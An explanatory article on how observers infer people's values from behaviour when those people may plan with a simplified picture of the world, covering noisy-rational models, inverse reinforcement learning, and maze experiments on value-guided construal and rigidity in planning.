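# Inferring values from people who plan with a simplified picture of the world

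## How values are inferred from what people do

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers try to infer what people value from what they do. An economist may use the roads commuters choose to estimate how much they would pay for a shorter trip. A company that trains a chatbot asks people which of two answers they prefer and fits a numerical score to their choices. These inferences require an assumption about how values lead to behaviour, because two people with different values can act alike if they know different things or think the matter through to different depths.

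Researchers who infer values from behavior usually assume that people have an accurate picture of their situation and choose well, apart from random errors. In a competing account from cognitive science, people plan well but use a simplified picture that leaves out parts of the real situation. The two accounts often lead to the same conclusions. When they differ, an observer who relies on the wrong one can mistake a person's ignorance for a preference.

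### The parts of the problem

Suppose a woman leaves her flat to buy coffee. Café A is on the street, and Café B is in a courtyard behind a door that looks locked but isn't. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger version of this example, with a bakery in a closed courtyard. The woman is the *demonstrator*, the person whose behaviour supplies the evidence. The *observer* is the person or program that infers her values from that behaviour.

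The standard mathematical description of her morning is a Markov decision process. A *state* is whatever about the situation affects what happens next, which here is where she is standing. An *action* is something she can do from there, such as walking on or pushing the door. The *dynamics* are the rules for how actions change the world. They are written T(s' | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. In the real street, pushing the door leads to the courtyard with probability 1. The *reward function* R(s, a) represents her values by giving a number for how good each action in each state is for her, perhaps a small penalty for every step and a large reward for a coffee she likes. A *policy* represents her plan by giving the probability that she takes each action in each state.

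From R and T one can compute Q(s, a), the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) max Q(s', b)

The sum is over the possible next states s', the maximum is over the actions b open to her there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Q depends on T because the value of pushing the door depends on where it leads, so anyone who has T wrong will get Q wrong too, even with R exactly right.

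Planning uses R and T to produce a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works in the opposite direction, inferring R from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) for a demonstrator who behaves optimally. Some engineers want the reward function only to get a robot to copy an expert. Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that it then hardly matters whether the inferred function matches what the expert really cared about. The match is essential when the aim is to learn what a person values.

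In its Bayesian form, the inference is one line:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how plausible the observer found each reward function beforehand. P(behaviour | R), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with reward function R would have done what she did. For a walk of several steps, the observer multiplies together the probabilities that her policy gives to each step. The data don't include that policy, so the observer has to assume some rule that turns each candidate R into a policy, and that rule is a model of the demonstrator.

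Under the strictest rule, she always takes an action with the highest Q. If she makes one wrong turn, that turn has probability zero under her true reward function, so the observer has to rule that function out.

### The noisy-rational model

The common remedy is to let her err, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available to her. This is the *noisy-rational model*, or Boltzmann rationality, named after the Boltzmann distribution in physics. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. With two options, the odds of her choosing the better one are exp(β × the gap in Q). If she picks her favourite 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so β times the gap is about 2.2. If the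 gap doubles, the odds become 81 to 1.

One reason to favor this formula is that separate arguments lead to it. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, roughly that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The formula follows from this axiom if an option's attractiveness also grows exponentially with its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start instead from a person whose average reward is within some margin of the best available. Of all the choice rules that fit that description, the noisy-rational one has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that description. A wider margin gives a lower β.

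Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the discrete-choice models that Daniel McFadden published in 1973 and John Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987, the person makes no errors. She always takes the option with the highest total value, which includes passing influences (rain, a friend at the corner table) that she sees and the observer doesn't. If those influences follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices appear to the observer to follow the formula above, with β equal to one over the scale of the influences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find them nearly equivalent mathematically, apart from details such as whether Q allows for influences still to come. The noise in the formula can therefore represent either mistakes or good reasons that the observer can't see.

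The formula is also practical because it gives a smooth likelihood that a computer can maximise. Rawat and Rust describe an early application in which a model of this form correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data held back for testing. The formula also covers a wide range of evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat comparing two options, pushing a robot's arm and switching the robot off all as noisy choices from a set of alternatives.

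Perhaps the best argument for the noisy-rational model is that it can work even when it misdescribes how people choose. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer with unlimited data who assumes noisy rationality will still recover a reward function with the correct best policies, whatever the exact shape of the noise, provided that in every state the demonstrator sometimes tries each action and takes the truly best ones most often. An observer who assumes strict optimality loses this guarantee if the demonstrator departs from it at all. (If the observer also wants to rank all the inferior policies correctly, the noisy-rational model can be wrong only about the rationality parameter, β.) Experiments in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also support the model. An observer who estimates β from the data, instead of fixing it in advance, can approximate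 many known systematic biases as noise and infers rewards better as a result. Setting β too high does the most damage, because the observer then interprets every mistake as a deliberate choice.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls this the standard model of human decision-making in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies use to train language models on people's preferences between outputs. The paper notes that standard approaches treat β as a fixed constant.

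One objection to assuming noisy rationality is that people's mistakes aren't random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, all of which push choices in a consistent direction. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer who assumed noisy rationality when the simulated person had some other defect, such as short-sightedness, inferred the reward much worse than one who knew the defect. In many cases, knowing the type of defect was enough for a large improvement, even if the observer got its degree wrong. This is compatible with the more favourable results for an estimated β, because a low β makes an observer less sure of the conclusion, which is often an improvement, but doesn't show what the demonstrator was getting wrong.

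The noisy-rational model does not allow for mistaken beliefs about what follows from what, because Q contains T, and the model takes T to be the true dynamics. Economists call the assumption that these beliefs are correct "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust call it strong and possibly dubious. The tolerance for error that Skalse and Abate proved does not cover wrong dynamics. If the dynamics are wrong, none of the standard models is guaranteed to give the observer exactly the right best policies. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in T to do little harm, but left that question open. In the café example, if the woman would prefer B but believes the door won't open, the action she takes most often is the wrong one, because she makes the same mistake every morning rather than at random.

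### Planning well over a simpler world

The rival model uses the same formula with different dynamics. The demonstrator acts optimally or nearly optimally, but she plans with *internal dynamics* T̃, which may be simpler than the true T. Under her T̃, pushing the door leaves her standing on the pavement, so the Q of every route to café B includes the walk but no coffee. She therefore goes to A regardless of how much she values B's coffee, and this choice is consistent with an arbitrarily high β.

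The observer now has two unknowns, and Rane and colleagues write the problem as a joint inference:

P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The idea that people plan with a simplified picture of the world goes back to 1955. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser whose reasoning fits the information and computing power that people actually have. One of his suggestions was that people deliberately simplify their model of a situation until they can compute with it. He tried a similar simplification on chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By searching only for clearly won positions, and checking the opponent's replies to moves that led there, Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

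*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turned this tradition into a definition. The best mental procedure for a situation is the one, among those a brain can run, with the highest expected value of its result minus an expected penalty for the time and mental effort it uses. *Resource rationality* is the view that people come reasonably close to this, and so make good use of limited time, memory and attention. They don't have to work out the best procedure themselves, because evolution and learning have mostly found it already. The view covers habits and stopping at the first option that is good enough, as well as simplified dynamics. *Value-guided construal* applies it to planning, with the theory that people choose the simplified picture that best balances usefulness and simplicity.

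A closely related theory in economics is Christopher Sims's *rational inattention*, in which people ration their attention as well as they can. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of shoppers who don't become thriftier as their bank balance falls, although they could check it for free. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if the effort of learning about the options has a certain mathematical form, the best policy produces noisy-rational choices, which gives β yet another meaning. Unlike Luce's axiom, their theory allows a new option to make a person more likely to pick an existing one, because the new option changes what is worth finding out.

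Xavier Gabaix's 2014 sparsity model is even closer to the café example. His decision-maker ignores most variables completely, whereas Sims's shoppers spread their attention thinly over everything. She attends to a few variables, chosen for how much they vary and how much they affect the outcome, and assumes default values for the rest. She then takes the best action in this simplified world. A woman whose default for unfamiliar doors is "shut" would behave just like the one with the simplified T̃.

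If people may be planning with a simplified picture of the world, more combinations of beliefs and goals can explain what they do. Many reward functions produce the same behaviour even when people plan with the true dynamics and the data are unlimited. Rawat and Rust show that the problem gets much worse when beliefs are also unknown, because the unknown transition probabilities alone outnumber the facts about behaviour that could determine them. Researchers usually handle this by studying cases where they already know either the beliefs or the goals. For example, an economic study of professional tennis could estimate servers' beliefs about their own serves because nobody doubts that they want to win. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that when both are unknown, even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out that a person is carefully doing the opposite of what she wants.

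Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think resource rationality may supply the missing restriction. It allows only errors that save effort without too much loss, and it can give an observer reason to put more weight on choices people have thought about for longer. That seems right, but somebody still has to specify what takes effort and how much. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models, and write that it is too early to know how closely people follow it. Rawat and Rust add that researchers have done relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason under such limits, or on distinguishing a failure to optimise from false beliefs.

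### Four ways to miss a café

Suppose the woman walks past the door and buys her coffee at A. She may not want what B sells. She may not know that the door opens. She may know it opens, having used it last spring, but still have planned this morning's walk using only the streets. Or she may have meant to go to B but absentmindedly walked to A while thinking about work.

Only the first of these concerns her values. The noisy-rational model represents not wanting with R and slipping with β. It doesn't represent ignorance or a door left out of the plan, so an observer who uses it will attribute both to some mixture of distaste and carelessness. Simon had already distinguished all the alternatives open to a person from the subset that she "considers" or "perceives", a distinction the model lacks. Jeon and colleagues see the same danger. An observer who offers a person two options to compare knows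 what they are, but when she simply acts, the observer has to guess what she was choosing from, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

Simplified dynamics cover both a woman who never knew about the door and one who knew but left it out of her plan, and on a given morning both take the same walk. The distinction still matters because someone who left the door out only needs a reminder, while someone who never knew about it needs to be told. If people simplify in a resource-rational way, raising the stakes should also bring a forgotten door back into the plan. For example, if café A triples its prices, a woman who had left the door out may remember the courtyard. A woman who has never heard of the door won't learn about it from the higher prices alone, though she might start looking for alternatives.

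### One coffee, two observers

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose an observer initially thinks the woman is equally likely to prefer café A or café B, and that a person who knows about both cafés picks her favourite 90% of the time. The woman picks A.

The noisy-rational observer assumes that she knew about the door. Under that assumption, a woman who prefers A goes to A with probability 0.9, and one who prefers B does so with probability 0.1. If the observer starts from even odds, seeing her go to A lowers the probability that she prefers B to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%.

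A second observer thinks it 50% likely that she did not know the door was unlocked. A woman who didn't know goes to A for certain, since as far as she can tell there is nowhere else to go. Picture eighty women, twenty for each combination of taste and knowledge, and count how many end up at A:

| | Knew about the door | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Prefers B | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

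Of the 60 women drinking coffee at A, 22 would rather be at B. The second observer therefore sees a 37% chance that this woman would rather be at B, compared with the first observer's 10%. Of the same 60 women, 40 didn't know about the door, so the probability that this woman didn't know has risen from 50% to 67%. If the second observer had been certain that she didn't know, he could have learned nothing about her taste from her choice, and the probability that she would rather be at B would have stayed at 50%.

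These figures depend on the assumption that taste and knowledge are unrelated, which probably wouldn't hold for real cafés because people tend to find out about places they would like. If four in five of the women who prefer B know about the door, and still only half of the others do, the 37% drops to 23%.

The noisy-rational observer can also reach 37% without considering the doors, by assuming that the demonstrator picks her favourite only 63% of the time. An estimated β can absorb a systematic error in this way. After one coffee, the two observers are equally unsure about what she likes, but they disagree about why she went to A. The noisy-rational observer thinks she chooses carelessly and would continue to do so even if both doors were open. The other expects her to follow her taste 90% of the time once someone shows her the courtyard.

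## Maze experiments on how people simplify a problem before planning

An observer who allows that people may plan with a simplified model of how the world works needs a way to tell which simplifications are likely. Value-guided construal offers a rule for which simplified picture a person with given goals should use. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) stated the rule mathematically and tested it on 825 people who planned routes through small mazes on a computer screen.

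### Building a simplified world

A *construal* is the simplified version of a task that a person uses to plan. Ho and colleagues build it from separate cause-effect relations. In a living room, one relation might be that walking into the couch causes a collision, and another that pulling on the coffee table moves it. Someone whose construal includes the table but not the couch may expect no trouble dragging the table across the room, but she may back into the couch when she tries.

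Each relation φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible next state s' after action a in state s. To get the dynamics of a construal c, multiply together the relations it contains and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

T_c(s' | s, a) ∝ Π φ(s' | s, a), over every φ in c

In a maze, the relation for ordinary movement says that pressing an arrow key moves the player one square with probability 0.99999 and leaves her in place with probability 0.00001. Each obstacle has a relation that rules out entering its squares. When she tries to enter one, multiplying the two relations leaves only the 0.00001 probability of staying in place, which rescaling raises to 1. Without that small probability, every product would be zero and there would be nothing to rescale. If the construal leaves the obstacle out, the player imagines walking straight through it.

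The construal differs from the real task only in its dynamics. The states, available actions and reward function are the same, so T_c is one kind of internal dynamics T̃, and simplifying does not change a person's values.

She works out the best plan π_c for the simplified world, but has to carry it out in the real one. Ho and colleagues therefore score the plan by U(π_c), the total reward it earns under the true dynamics T. They then subtract the number of elements in the construal, written |c|, to get the *value of representation*:

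VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

They liken the price |c| to the length of a program that would describe the simplified dynamics, and note that it generalises sparsity models of inattention such as Gabaix's. To allow for imperfect selection, they use the noisy-rational formula again, this time for choosing a construal rather than an action:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

The temperature α is the inverse of β, so at a low temperature the best construal has nearly all the probability. Ho and colleagues set α to 0.1 in the predictions they registered before collecting data. The predicted chance that a person has a given obstacle in mind is the total probability of all the construals that contain it.

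### A barrier and a block

Suppose a player's goal lies eight squares to her right, in the same row. A barrier three squares tall stands between them, centred on that row, so the shortest route in the actual maze goes two squares up or down and back again, which takes 12 steps. A small block sits in a far corner, away from any sensible route. As in the experiments, each step carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The total penalty for 12 steps is then 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹¹, or about 11.4.

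| The construal includes | What its plan does in the real maze | Score | Elements | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier only | Goes round in 12 steps | −11.4 | 1 | −12.4 |
| Barrier and block | Goes round in 12 steps | −11.4 | 2 | −13.4 |
| Neither | Pushes into the barrier for ever | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Block only | Pushes into the barrier for ever | −100 | 1 | −101 |

The best construal includes only the barrier. It scores 1 higher than the complete picture, which is penalized by 1 for including the block. At a temperature of 0.1, this difference makes the best construal e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the complete picture. At a temperature of 1, the player would include the useless block 27% of the time.

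The −100 comes from treating a plan as a fixed rule for what to do in each square. In the square before the barrier the rule is to press right, so the player presses right for ever, and the penalties of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on add up to 100. A real person would bump into the barrier once or twice and then go round it, so this calculation greatly exaggerates the harm of forgetting the barrier.

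The exaggeration also hides how little the example depends on the penalty for keeping an obstacle in mind. Ho and colleagues assume this penalty equals one step, but the barrier-only construal would still be the best in this maze if the penalty were a tenth of a step or eighty steps. Mazes with obstacles like these can show that people leave out useless things, but they provide little evidence about how much effort people find it takes to keep things in mind.

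The start and goal share a row here because, if the goal lay diagonally across the grid, the best construal may leave out an obstacle that stands in the way. Many routes would tie for shortest, and Ho and colleagues have the player pick at random among tied moves. Suppose her construal omits a one-square obstacle, and two moves look equally good from the square next to it. If she bumps into it, she may pick the other direction next time, so the omission adds about one step on average, and only if her route takes her there. That is less than the penalty for including the obstacle.

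According to a companion post, also titled *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a quick way to test whether an obstacle is relevant is to check whether removing it would change the best route. This test works for the barrier and the block, but it differs slightly from the formula. If two obstacles each block the same narrow passage, removing only one leaves the passage blocked, so both fail the test. Yet a player who forgets both will walk into the passage and get stuck. Under the formula, she needs to remember only one of them, and it doesn't matter which, so each gets a probability of about 50%.

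### What people noticed in the first mazes

The first experiment used twelve mazes, each an 11 × 11 grid. Every maze had black walls in the shape of a plus sign at its centre, and seven blue obstacles of four squares each that changed from maze to maze. Participants moved a circle to the goal with the arrow keys. A green square on the goal shrank whenever they hesitated, and they earned ten cents if they arrived before it disappeared, which encouraged them to work out a route and then follow it without stopping.

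After each maze, Ho and colleagues highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked, "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" Participants answered on an eight-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The analysis covered 161 people and 84 obstacles. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) report in *Control of mental representations in human planning*, an earlier version of the article, that the model gave only 2 of the 84 obstacles a probability between 10% and 90% of being included in the simplified picture. They therefore divided the obstacles at a predicted probability of 0.5, divided them again at an average awareness of 0.5, and compared the two divisions. The match was far better than chance (p = 0.0000016) but well short of perfect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52. Across individual answers, reported awareness was higher by 0.133, just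 under one point on the eight-point scale, for each standard deviation increase in predicted probability.

These participants could see the obstacles as they moved, so they may have noticed the ones they passed. In a follow-up, 162 people had up to a minute to plan before moving. After their first step, the obstacles became invisible but still blocked the way. On half of the trials, the researchers stopped participants after two steps and immediately asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. The effect shrank only a little, to 0.115 in the follow-up as a whole and 0.106 on the trials that stopped early. People had apparently picked out which obstacles mattered before they started moving.

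### Relevant obstacles far from the route

An obstacle that affects the best route is usually close to it, so in most mazes the relevant obstacles are also the nearby ones. Ho and colleagues designed four more mazes to separate relevance from nearness. Each contained a "critical" obstacle that blocked an entire alternative route to the goal but was far from the route a good planner would take. A person choosing between the two routes needs to know about this obstacle, but she would miss it if she noticed only what lay along her path.

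Another test with these mazes measured people's memory of the obstacles, so it didn't rely on their reports about their own awareness. The obstacles again vanished once the participant moved. Afterwards, 78 people saw the grid with only the central walls and two obstacles, one green and one yellow. One was where an obstacle had been, and the other was a decoy. Participants chose which one they thought had been in the maze and rated their confidence. Someone who remembered nothing would get about half right by guessing.

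When the model's predicted probability was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer nearly doubled and confidence was 0.104 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate group of 78 people who answered the awareness question instead, reported awareness was 0.175 higher, a larger increase than in the original mazes. As the model predicts, participants remembered the distant critical obstacles better than the irrelevant ones.

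People could still remember an obstacle well for reasons other than planning, such as its eye-catching position. To check this, Ho and colleagues matched new participants with people from the planning experiments. In one control, 88 people saw the same patterns for as long as their counterparts had spent planning, but had to press a key if a red dot appeared. In another, 80 people followed their counterparts' exact routes by collecting "breadcrumbs" that appeared every two steps, so they didn't need to plan. Both groups then took the same memory test.

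Looking at a maze and walking through it seem to explain little of the construal model's apparent effect on planners' memory accuracy, but more than half of its apparent effect on their confidence. To test this, the analysis included the control groups' average answers for each obstacle. If looking and walking were enough to produce the pattern, those answers should explain the planners' answers, and the model should add nothing. The model still added a lot for accuracy, where its coefficient on the log-odds scale fell only from 0.648 to 0.58. For confidence, its coefficient fell from 0.104 to 0.039.

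### Uncovering obstacles with a mouse

Memory tests take place after planning is over, so to observe planning as it happened, Ho and colleagues hid the obstacles and let participants uncover them one at a time by moving the mouse over them. Participants could uncover nothing more once they pressed an arrow key. The researchers recorded which obstacles people uncovered and for how long, with 167 people on the original mazes and 179 on the critical ones.

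When an obstacle's predicted probability was one standard deviation higher, the odds that someone would uncover it doubled in the original mazes and slightly more than doubled in the critical mazes. Among the obstacles people uncovered, the same increase was associated with about 17% more viewing time in the original mazes and 45% more in the critical ones.

These results support the model, but participants can uncover an obstacle without planning with it, since they have to look at it before they can decide that it doesn't matter. The extra viewing time may be more informative, because they could have looked away as soon as they saw that an obstacle was useless.

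### Ten other explanations

People might also keep the whole maze in mind and search through possible routes, most promising first. They would then remember the obstacles the search ran into, without having chosen which ones to represent. Ho and colleagues simulated this by running two kinds of search program on the complete mazes, 200 times each. Both programs began with correct distances for a maze that had the central walls but no obstacles. The researchers counted how often each obstacle blocked the search on its way to the goal. Because the programs search outward from the start, they tend to run into obstacles near it, including those down dead ends that look promising at first. In value-guided construal, being near the start does not in itself make an obstacle more likely to be represented.

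The two search scores were among ten alternative predictors of what people would notice. Two others came from theories about how people represent space: an obstacle's distance from the bottlenecks that connect regions of the maze, and how much it overlapped with the route a person would take if there were no obstacles. The remaining six were the obstacle's distance from the start, the goal, the central walls, the centre of the grid and the participant's own path, and when the participant came closest to it.

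Ho and colleagues put all of these and the construal prediction into one statistical model, then removed them one at a time to see how much worse the model fitted. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra predictors and rises as the fit worsens. The table compares the increase from removing the construal prediction with the largest increase from removing any rival. Where participants hadn't yet walked anywhere, the researchers used distance from the best routes instead of distance from the path taken.

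| Measure | AIC increase without construal | Largest increase without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, original mazes | 499 | 1,080 (distance from path taken) |
| Awareness, obstacles hidden during walk | 280 | 508 (distance from path taken) |
| Awareness, walk stopped after two steps | 204 | 244 (distance from best routes) |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 (distance from path taken) |
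| Recall confidence, critical mazes | 179 | 9 (distance from centre) |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 (distance from path taken) |
| Uncovering, original mazes | 292 | 163 (distance from best routes) |
| Viewing time, original mazes | 175 | 113 (distance from bottlenecks) |
| Uncovering, critical mazes | 181 | 94 (overlap with obstacle-free route) |
| Viewing time, critical mazes | 249 | 38 (distance from centre) |

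In the original mazes, nearness to the route explained people's awareness better than the construal did, by a factor of about two when they walked the whole route. Nearness was still slightly better when the researchers stopped the walk after two steps, so people must have paid attention to whatever lay along the route they had in mind as well as to what they walked past. The critical mazes, which were designed to separate relevance from nearness, favour the construal model by a wide margin. The search scores did much worse than the construal model on every measure.

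Ho and colleagues also tried a more flexible version of their model. In the basic version, people choose one construal and keep it, so an obstacle is either in or out for the whole plan. In the extended version, the player can change her construal at every step, and the model penalizes only the elements she adds. She can therefore recover from a bad construal, unlike the player who pushes into the barrier forever. For each obstacle, this version predicts the share of the time that she has it in mind, which can be any value from 0 to 1.

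With its noise settings adjusted to the data, the extended version accounted for 53% of the variation between obstacles in average awareness in the original mazes, and 87% of the variation in recall accuracy in the critical mazes. The 87% probably overstates the fit, because the four critical mazes had only twenty obstacles in total and the researchers picked the best of 300 combinations of settings separately for each measure. Some of the remaining variation has to do with how visual attention works, since *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) found that awareness spills over from one obstacle to its neighbours.

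### How a person could find a good construal

To generate their predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer list every possible construal, plan with each one and test each plan in the real maze. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and twenty would allow more than a million. The researchers asked whether people end up with roughly the construals that an ideal planner would choose. They don't propose that people check every construal, and they leave how people arrive at their construals to later work.

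Finding out exactly how good a simplified picture is requires testing its plan against the full picture. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that searching for the best simplified picture therefore takes more computation than planning with everything included. If people simplify to save effort, they can't be choosing their simplifications this way.

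Chen and colleagues propose that people build the construal while they plan. A person starts with an almost empty picture, plans a route through it and imagines walking it. Before each imagined step, she checks the next square in the real maze. If it contains an obstacle, she adds the obstacle to her picture and plans again from where she is. She may also forget obstacles she no longer needs. When she reaches the goal in her imagination, she has a route that works and a short list of obstacles, without having compared one construal with another.

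In a reanalysis of the 2022 maze data, this "just-in-time" model predicted recall in the critical mazes slightly better than the best version of value-guided construal, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The two models' predictions correlated at 0.95 with each other, so the recall data provide little basis for choosing between them. The just-in-time model was much better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. However, the mouse task suits the newer model rather well, because participants can't know which hidden obstacles matter until they find them, so they more or less have to explore along a route they are considering.

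Chen and colleagues found a sharper contrast in a different task, in which people predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles would deflect the ball without changing the bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal implies that people should ignore these obstacles, but participants remembered them well. Across obstacles, recall correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal. People seem to have remembered the obstacles their imagined ball hit, even when those obstacles didn't affect the answer. Predicting a ball's fall is different from choosing a route, so this doesn't overturn the maze results, but it is evidence against the idea that usefulness alone determines what people represent.

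For an observer, the two accounts differ most when a person has two promising routes, one of which is blocked further along. Under value-guided construal, she takes the blockage into account whichever route she takes. Under the just-in-time account, she notices it only if she happens to consider that route first, so two people with the same values and the same view of the maze can plan with different pictures of it. An observer who knew their values exactly still couldn't tell which picture each person was using.

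### What the routes reveal

In the toy maze, a player who plans with only the barrier takes the same 12-step routes as one who plans with everything, so her moves don't show that she left out the block. An observer who assumes that she knows the true dynamics would be wrong about her thinking but would still infer her goal correctly.

Similarly, anyone who simplifies as well as the theory supposes uses a construal that scores at least as well as the complete one, so any extra steps must be offset by the elements left out. If she leaves out five obstacles, she can lose at most the equivalent of five steps, and in most of these mazes she would probably lose nothing. Ho and colleagues could have learned little from routes alone about what people were leaving out, and they did not use routes as a measure.

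The experimenters also knew what their participants wanted, because they marked the goal on the screen and paid people to reach it. As in the tennis study, they could therefore study the simplified dynamics with the reward function already known. The maze experiments support one part of the joint inference, that people's pictures of a task depend fairly predictably on their goals. They don't test whether an observer can infer an unknown goal from behaviour.

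*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that work on value-guided construal had also been limited to simple, discrete tasks to keep the experiments tightly controlled. Participants could see everything they needed on the screen or reveal it with the mouse, so these studies only cover what people leave out of a plan when the information is available to them.

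Participants could leave out only obstacles, which makes a maze look more open than it is. The woman who forgets the courtyard door on her way to buy coffee makes the opposite mistake, because her street looks more closed than it is. The formula can represent her mistake too. The default relation would give her a 0.00001 chance of getting through the wall, and a relation for the door would rule out staying on the pavement, so including the door would make entry certain. But the maze experiments don't show whether people forget openings the same way they forget obstacles. A player who forgets an obstacle that matters will bump into it, so she and anyone watching will learn that she had the maze wrong. The woman who forgets the door walks to café A as planned, so her walk doesn't reveal her mistake.

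## When people simplify badly: habit and attention

If people always used the best construal, an observer could work out a person's construal of a task from her goals alone. That no longer works if she keeps a construal that suited earlier tasks, or if she includes useless details because of where they happen to be. Later maze experiments found evidence of both.

### Learning to ignore a shortcut

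In an experiment published in 1935, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People kept missing this because they thought of the box only as a container, an error psychologists call functional fixedness. Mark Ho, who led the 2022 maze study, points out in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they accepted the solution once they saw it. They already knew that a box can hang on a wall but didn't use that knowledge, just as the woman knows about the courtyard door but leaves it out of her plan.

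Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning*, looked for the same error in mazes whose obstacles were blocks with notches cut into them. A player can picture the blocks as solid, or include the notches and see that some are ways through. Ho compares the simpler picture to the way people walking in a city usually treat a building as one large obstacle, although it is a network of rooms and corridors. These mazes let the researchers test whether people forget openings as well as obstacles.

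In two preregistered studies, with 377 and 294 participants, people solved twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. When they could do without the notches, they tended to ignore them, and they kept doing so in later mazes where a notch offered a better route.

*Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, a set of lecture slides by Ho, gives a coefficient of −1.90 (standard error 0.17) for the effect of training in the larger study. The slides don't label the outcome. If the coefficient refers to the log-odds of finding the better route, as the type of test suggests, unhelpful training reduced those odds by 85%, enough to take a player from finding the shortcut half the time to finding it about 13% of the time. The habit seems to have worn off slowly, since the effect of training weakened by only 0.09 with each maze (p = 0.03), or about 0.6 between the first test maze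 and the last.

### Whether it is rational to keep an old picture

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths explain this rigidity by two mental costs, a complexity cost for keeping the notches in mind on every maze and a switching cost for changing from one kind of picture to another. In their computational model, a player has either a blocks-only picture or a blocks-and-notches picture on each maze, and plans as well as she can with it. The model with both costs explained people's routes best, and the complexity cost also predicted their reaction times. The reaction times are important evidence because a switching cost fitted only to people's routes might do little more than redescribe their stubbornness.

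Suppose a notch shortens the route by four steps, keeping notches in mind takes effort equivalent to one step per maze, and switching to doing so takes a one-time effort equivalent to ten. Switching isn't worthwhile for a single maze, because the net gain is only three steps. Over eight such mazes the gain is 24, which more than makes up for the effort of switching. Whether the player should switch therefore depends on how many more of these mazes she expects, and after twelve mazes with useless notches she has little reason to expect any.

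She also can't tell that a notch would save her four steps until she has thought about the notch. Chen and colleagues raised the same difficulty about choosing the best construal. The experiments are good evidence that people act as if switching took effort, but weaker evidence that they weigh that effort correctly against the gain.

Another explanation is that people have habits about which actions to consider. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. People thought of options that had served them well before, even when that past success was irrelevant to the current decision. They then compared those few options carefully. A player who chooses this way could picture the notches accurately and still never think of walking through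 one. The link between complexity and reaction times favours the construal explanation, but the player's route would be much the same under either explanation.

Experience can also improve people's simplifications. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) asked 70 people to work out how the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks affected one another. At each step, participants chose to see coarse, medium or fine measurements. Fine measurements distinguished more values but were noisier, and medium ones were detailed enough for the goals participants had to reach.

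Over four tasks, the share of choices for a medium level of detail rose from 35% to 46%, while the share for a coarse level fell from 25% to 17%. This counts against the idea that people want as little detail as possible. Participants who used the medium level more also reached more goals, although the correlation was modest (0.24) and Dai and colleagues don't treat it as cause and effect. Their participants had to choose a level of detail at every step, whereas players in the notch mazes never had to reconsider theirs, so habits may be strongest where nothing prompts a person to choose again.

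### Details that get in because of where they are

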